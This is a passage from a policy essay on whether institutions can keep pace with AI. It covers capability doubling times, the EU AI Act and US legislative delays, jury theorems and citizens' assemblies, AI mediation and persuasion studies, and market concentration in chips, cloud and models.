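|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, since 2019) | 3 times | 11 times | 52 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking tasks) | 6 times | 34 times | 365 times |
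| 4 months (AISI, from METR's data) | 8 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |
| 3 months (METR, since 2024, rounded) | 16 times | 256 times | about 10,000 times |

The right-hand column calls for caution because small errors in d become large errors in the result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. Even so, a 10% error either way turns the 64 into anything from 44 to about 100. The horizons themselves were much less certain than the doubling time, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

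The doubling time may also be getting shorter. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that before publication Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. If task length doubled every four months for one year and every two months for the next, it would grow 512-fold over the two years, compared with 64-fold if the doubling time stayed at four months. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the following twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

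### Task length and power over society

A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long does not have 64 times as much effect on the world. These tests use self-contained tasks whose answers a computer can usually check. AISI's hacking tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and its larger simulations used small company networks that nobody was defending.

Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical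 arguments.

Real workplaces are messier still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from actual work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks imply. He found that the length of tasks models completed with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This covers only five months, and Anthropic has not released comparable data.

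The formula can also understate the harm, because some dangers have a threshold. A model that can complete nine tenths of an attack on its own may do little harm, while a slightly better one that finishes it may do a great deal. In AISI's tests, no model had completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" until a later version of Mythos Preview did so in three attempts out of ten. So the formula estimates how outdated a law's description of the technology is likely to be, but not how much damage will happen in the meantime.

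### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before almost any other government had proposed a general law on AI. But the proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and it had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. Legislators then had to write rules for these models while still negotiating the rest of the law, and they reached agreement in December 2023.

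The act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. Deciding on the law took 40 of those months, and preparing to enforce it took the other 24. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown more than 500-fold over those 64 months.

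Enforcement of the high-risk duties will take longer. They were due to apply in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices, but the EU has postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The product rules will therefore apply four years after the act entered into force, which is longer than the EU took to pass it. Ojanen and colleagues saw the Commission's deregulatory proposals, made amid growing geopolitical competition, as a sign that a law designed to be "future-proof" was already wavering.

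### The US Congress

Congress noticed AI reasonably early. Senate leaders held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023 with company heads, researchers and campaigners. Three years later, Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so nearly all of the American delay has been in deciding what to do.

Much of the argument is about whether federal law should override state law. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so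 the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single, light national standard.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, stalled over the same question. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with a clause that would have stopped states from adding major new duties in several areas. In November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

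The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed who will decide on AI laws. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House against 173, and 56 in the Senate against 44. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 56% from one exit poll, and adds that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Voters clearly want something done, but the poll question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on how to test a frontier model.

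The new Democratic majorities also have limited power. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republicans. The Associated Press reported that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted in favour. Democrats also disagree among themselves. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

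Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier AI developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, because the public is more engaged and states have put pressure on Congress.

### Amodei on when to legislate

In June 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thought that another year or two of this trend would likely lead to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Congress can take longer than that to pass one law.

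Amodei had not always wanted binding rules. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic already believed that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or might escape human control. But nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take, how to test for it or what would reduce it, so a law written then could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the effort. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own policy.

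Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Such laws help people notice dangers sooner, and they leave the harder decisions until there is better evidence. By mid-2026 Amodei thought that evidence had arrived, above all in the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. He called for compulsory independent testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. He worried that policymakers were at least a year behind, which is long enough for an eightfold increase at a doubling time of four months.

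His reasons for waiting were good, and they match the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. But as Collingridge predicted, waiting made regulation harder, because between 2023 and 2026 AI companies became much richer and their customers much more dependent on them. Developers also have an interest in believing that rules are premature.

Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes and may need much stricter rules, but he does not want to write those rules yet. If a law takes several years and the next stage is a year or two away, a government that waits for clear evidence will act too late. He proposes preparing now so that governments can respond faster next time, though he doesn't say how Congress would manage it.

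In medicine, he worries that slow institutions will delay cures rather than safeguards. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he expects AI to produce far more candidate drugs than regulators can handle.

### The case that institutions have time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because their buildings were laid out around a single steam engine that drove every machine through a central shaft. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once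 owners had redesigned their factories. Adoption is slower still in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of existing regulation.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the formula should use the speed at which people adopt AI instead of the doubling time, and institutions can watch that adoption and adjust. They therefore prefer to make society more resilient, for example by improving computer network defences, and oppose drastic early restrictions on who may build AI. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's new open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

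Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, but weaker for harms that don't depend on an institution adopting AI, such as a criminal using it to break into a network. They would answer that defenders can use the same tools, which is true of those who update their systems promptly. The companies that build AI also adopt it almost at once. Infobae reported that METR attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, with great uncertainty, to the company's use of AI in its own work.

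History partly supports the patient view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviewed forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that the most extreme version of the Collingridge dilemma is false. Rules for cars and factories usually arrived late, but they caught up. They worked best where a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, such as air pollution from a new industrial process. The article counts a late rule as a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. It also lists diffuse, loosely defined technological capabilities among the hardest things to manage, and AI fits that description well.

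Slow lawmaking can be useful. Governments have grave powers, as Amodei concedes, and it is usually best that they not use them hastily. In 1996 Congress banned "indecent" material online wherever children might see it, after very little study of how the internet worked, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down the next year. If the EU had passed the AI Act within a year of its proposal, the law would have had no specific rules for the models behind ChatGPT. The slow procedure gave legislators time to notice the omission.

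Governments can also apply old laws to new tools. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. Italy's data-protection authority used a 2016 European privacy law to stop ChatGPT from processing Italians' data four months after the chatbot's release. OpenAI made changes and restored the service in Italy about a month later. Neither authority had to decide anything new about AI, because the law already recognised the kind of harm involved. But no comparable old law required developers to test whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it.

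American states have moved much faster than Congress. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many dealt with narrow matters such as faked images. But California, where several of the largest frontier developers are based, introduced, passed and brought into force SB 53, a disclosure law for such developers, within about a year. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026, although the same trade group asked the governor to veto it. After the midterms, Democrats will control the whole government in six more states, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may again act before Congress.

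States that pass laws quickly do not always enforce them quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Congress could still override state laws.

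## Whether collective judgement can be improved fast enough

A government gains little by passing laws sooner if the laws are bad, so it also needs good judgement. Groups sometimes judge better than any of their members, and mathematicians have worked out some of the conditions under which they do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that voters err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

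If three voters are each right 55% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or 16.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. The majority is therefore right a little over 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. For any odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. When p is 55%, this chance is about 84% with 101 voters and about 99.9% with 1,001.

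The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time.

Real voters rarely meet the independence condition. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but they have still seen the same evidence and learned to think in similar ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out. Suppose the shared evidence is helpful on three questions out of four, when each voter is right 60% of the time, and misleading on the fourth, when each is right only 40% of the time. The average voter is still right 55% of the time. But 101 voters reach the right verdict about 74% of the time, rather than the 84% expected if their votes were independent, and no number of extra voters can raise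 that above 75%, because adding voters doesn't cancel out the mistakes they share.

### The argument over democratic reason

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued that many people will usually govern better than a few clever ones. Nobody knows which problems a country will face next, so nobody can pick in advance the few people whose ways of thinking will solve them. Including everyone, or a random sample, is the safest way to get a variety of viewpoints. Discussion then weeds out bad arguments, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

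Landemore relied partly on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which described a computer simulation. In it, each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value. A problem-solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 points ahead, then 13, and stops when none of the three jumps helps. Hong and Page found that a group of ten chosen at random from the 6,840 possible problem-solvers reached higher values than a group of the ten that did best alone. The best ones tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places, as *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains.

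Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 article by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that whenever one gets stuck another can make progress, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Suppose there are six different solvers, and each can be drawn more than once. The theorem in effect compares fifty random draws, which will almost certainly include all six, with the "best fifty" of 10,000 draws, which will all be copies of the same solver. The random group therefore wins, but no country or employer ever faces that choice.

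Thompson also reran the simulation. Three of her ten best solvers used the same three numbers in a different order, which fits the idea that top performers are alike. But groups she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group, so she attributed the result to randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) claims that under realistic assumptions ability matters much more than diversity. Which matters more probably depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more for estimating a quantity and ability matters more for solving hard technical problems, both of which are part of regulating AI.

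In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn more, because a single vote almost never changes the result. He also argued that they err in the same direction rather than at random. If so, the jury theorem counts against democracy. He suggested trying "epistocracy", which gives more political power to people who know more. The usual reply comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who grants that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them reliably enough to justify their ruling the rest.

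Thompson's criticism invalidates a proof that Landemore used, but Landemore's argument can hold without it, since people with different lives do notice different problems. Brennan's criticism is more serious because it challenges the assumption that voters are trying to find the right answer at all.

All these results concern questions that have a correct answer, even if nobody knows it, such as how likely a new model is to help someone make a biological weapon. How many years of medical progress a country should give up to reduce that risk is a question about ends, and philosophers disagree about whether a vote on it can be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, jury theorems need only some standard of correctness that exists before the vote, such as values a society already shares. Shared values can't provide that standard in the many political disputes that are about values people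 don't share.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is one attempt to answer Brennan's complaint. Organisers pick members by lot so that the assembly resembles the population, and the members hear experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. A member of an assembly of a hundred has much more reason to study the subject than one voter among several million.

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, and recommended replacing a near-total constitutional ban. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. The whole process took eighteen months, which was quick for a question Irish politicians had avoided for decades. The French convention on climate was less successful. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered. Its 150 members had made 149 by June 2020, but he rejected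 three and his government weakened many others.

Assemblies on AI have had little influence so far. Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss what the European Union should do about AI, but negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act the previous December.

Consultation can also be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and campaigners went through many rounds of public discussion and produced a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patients widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The paper frames the difficulty as a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that a process can rarely be equal, open to everyone and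 thoughtful at once. For instance, a referendum is equal and open to everyone, but most voters spend little time on the question.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers, most of them at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, have tried to ease that trade-off by using AI as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

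Each member of a group of about five privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to simulate an election in which everyone had an equal vote. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised statements. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

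In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, though they had some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

Groups also disagreed less after mediation. In the first set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. But opinions also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The statements also reflected minority views. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the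 revised ones.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

The experiment measured agreement, and people can agree on something false. The assembly skipped the stage at which experts give evidence, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group may get a misinformed statement. Of the abilities in the working definition of political wisdom, the machine may help people act together and perhaps judge ends, but it does little to improve their foresight.

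Later work has disputed the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections from 2025. Volpe argued that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of deliberation, so maximising agreement may be the wrong aim for a system. Palomo Hernández argued that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI that supports the human relationships in politics, which private messages to a machine do little to strengthen.

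Others want to fix the design. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every possible group, because a rule that works well on average can still fail a particular group. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses the problem of scale. An AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but people's attention is still the limit because they have to read, write and come back. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but citizens may learn nothing from the arguments if only their representatives take part.

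Even a perfect mediator could not make a legislature act on what people had agreed.

### AI as a persuader

The same kind of model that helps people find common ground can also persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and since extended, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Christopher Summerfield, a co-author, also worked on the Habermas Machine.

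In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many more points AI moved it.

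| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
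| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The humans competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the topics. AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

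Conversations moved people more when they contained more factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. How strongly people felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This gives us less reason to hope that voters will ignore AI when it is wrong.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

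Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The people who had talked about donating were no more generous with a new £1 than the control group. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a country's politics, though one in the last week of a close election might matter. Nobody yet knows what years of daily conversations do. Unlike most voters, the participants were also paid to stay and listen to a stranger.

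### Relying on AI to think

AI that isn't used to persuade people can leave them better informed. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people investigated political questions. Those who used AI became more accurate and better at telling true from false, and improved about as much as those who used a search engine. Page also thinks citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against their past statements, which few people now have time to do.

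The worry is that people will stop practising judgement. Palfrey, in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, argues that democracy depends on citizens reaching their own conclusions, and that AI teaches them to value ease and speed instead. His article is an opinion piece, but some evidence supports his concern. In a 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The study was about school mathematics and used a 2023 model, so it is only indirect evidence about voters.

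Reliance on AI could also make a group's judgement worse even as it improves each member's. In the earlier example, 101 independent voters were each right 55% of the time. If each now has a one-in-five chance of copying the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, the average voter is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right about 82% of the time, down from 84%. With 1,001 voters, the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 80%, because the majority is nearly always wrong when the chatbot is. These numbers are invented, and a chatbot that is right 99% of the time would do much less damage. But the danger grows when most people consult the same one or two models. Competing chatbots would help only if they made different mistakes, and they are trained on much of the same text.

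### Tools from interested companies

Google is one of the companies that AI laws would regulate. If a citizens' assembly used a Google mediator such as the Habermas Machine to discuss those laws, the losing side could reasonably question the wording of the final statement. There is no evidence that the Habermas Machine is biased. In the virtual assembly, any slant in its statements did not predict which way opinion moved, though its own developers ran that test.

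Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work for Google DeepMind, concede in a 2026 paper that an opaque and unpredictable system can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces. They propose building fairness rules into the design and monitoring whether the system follows them. They also point out that whoever sets the voting rule can give minorities more weight. It therefore matters a great deal who sets the rule, though they note that this control is at least visible.

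Persuasion gives the companies another kind of power. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every campaign had the same AI, the supplier could favour some of them by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Page's hopeful scenario depends on AI companies having little central influence over what their models tell people. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that a model's good character can never substitute for the democratic process. That seems right even for a model with excellent judgement, since citizens who can't replace it or overrule its maker are still subject to domination.

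For deliberation, a public body could avoid much of this dependence. The original Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, with extra training for the task. There was evidence that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions. A parliament or university could therefore probably train its own mediator from an open-weight model, publish the voting rule, and run the same opinions through a second model to see whether the group statement changes. It would be much harder to do the same for the chatbots that millions of people consult privately, because the company chooses the training and can change it without telling anyone.

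## How concentrated control of AI is, and whether it will last

People who distrust one company's chatbot can use another's, provided that good alternatives exist. It is hard to say how many there are, because "a handful of companies control AI" can mean four things. It can mean that few companies sell AI, or that few own something every developer needs, such as advanced chips. It can also mean that few companies reach the highest capability, even if hundreds sell something weaker, or that few people make the decisions inside those companies.

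Each of these can be true while the others are false. In the 1990s hundreds of companies sold personal computers, but nearly all the machines ran Microsoft's Windows on a processor based on Intel's design, so Microsoft and Intel still set many of the terms.

Only a few people may run each company, which a count of companies also doesn't show. Anthropic's share prospectus gives its seven founders joint ownership of a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held about 60% of the votes in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Ten people could therefore outvote every other shareholder at three of the leading AI companies. Anthropic has defended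 this concentration by saying that control and capital need to be in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration among sellers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. If three firms have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. If one firm has 60% of a market and forty others have 1% each, the HHI is 3,640, even though customers have 41 sellers to choose from.

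Under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the line at 2,500. When a merger leaves a market above 1,800 and adds more than 100 points, the authorities presume that it may harm competition, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. A merger between firms with percentage shares a and b adds 2ab points, since (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab, so two firms with 8% each would add 128. A company that reaches 90% by making a better product breaks no rule, because the threshold applies to mergers.

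### Shares at each layer

Market shares are easiest to find for cloud services, where the market-research firm Synergy estimates them every quarter. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) report its latest figures. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated who owns the world's AI chips. Figures for chip sales and manufacture are older. Nvidia's share of sales comes from the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. TSMC's share of manufacture is a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimate, cited in Lehmacher's *Where Does Your AI Actually Run?* Where the sources give only the leading firms' shares, the last column shows the lowest HHI possible given those shares.

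| Layer | Leading shares | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet chip machines | ASML, 100% | 2026 | 10,000 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, over 90% | Undated estimate | Over 8,100 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip | Nvidia, 90% | 2023 | At least 8,100 |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | End of 2025 | At least 1,000 |
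| Cloud services | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | July to September 2026 | About 1,360 |

The bottom of the chain is close to monopoly, while cloud services fall below the threshold for high concentration, but both results need qualifying. Nvidia's 90% is a share of GPUs, so it excludes the TPU, a different kind of AI chip that Google designs mostly for its own data centres. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of these chips, and Google has begun to sell them to other data-centre operators. Nvidia therefore has more competition than its share suggests, while TSMC has less because it makes both companies' chips.

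The cloud market in the table includes ordinary business computing, and AI services make up only about a third of it. In the narrower market for renting raw computing power, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 74% in 2023. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's share of the wider cloud market fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three, while newer companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX took business from many established providers. The combined share of the top three fell only from 62% to 61%.

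The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its computing power among its own AI researchers, its other products and its cloud customers, some of which are its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied almost entirely on the big cloud companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A new developer could in principle rent some of the rest, but the leading developers' use is growing faster than the total. If a company with 12% tripled its computing power every year while the world's supply doubled, it would have about 40% after three years.

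### The market for models

The OECD notes that nobody has reliable market shares for AI models, but it has counted developers. The number making language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best quality available at a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Those eight are not all frontier companies, since a developer can qualify with a cheap model.

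Anthropic's accounts show how quickly a newcomer can rise. The company began in 2021, and its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, so it seems to have reached the front of the industry at a net cost of around $10 billion. Dozens of large companies and governments could afford that, though an ordinary start-up could not. Money is probably not the main barrier, or more of them would have succeeded.

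Staying at the frontier of AI costs much more. Mint reported that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing.

### Investors that are also suppliers

The HHI treats every firm as independent, but AI companies often aren't. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a correction in 2000. If a firm with share a owns a fraction f of a rival with share b, without any say in how it is run, the index rises by f × a × b. If a firm with 30% of a market buys a passive 12% stake in a rival with 20%, the index rises by 72 points, compared with 1,200 if the two had merged. A passive stake of that size weakens competition only slightly.

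Amazon's stake in Anthropic is limited to 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. But Amazon also has influence as a cloud supplier. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services over the next seven to ten years, about $114.5 billion on Google's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's, and many parts of its agreements require payment whether or not it uses the computers. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Rijo reports that it can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Google therefore earns money whether customers choose its own model, Gemini, or Anthropic's Claude.

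In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia with AI developers. The CMA then examined several of them under merger law and blocked none. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

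The FTC published a staff report in January 2025 on the deals between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies received rights to a share of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, to be consulted on important decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers and could give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor, but did not conclude that the deals broke the law. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, goes further and argues that these ties create only the appearance of competition.

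That claim is too strong for Anthropic, which buys from three rival clouds and several chip companies and has taken the lead from some of its investors. Suppliers also depend on developers, since a supplier that has built data centres for one very large customer can't easily afford to lose it. Sharma's argument fits better when a developer has only one supplier, as OpenAI largely did until early 2025.

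### What pushes towards fewer firms

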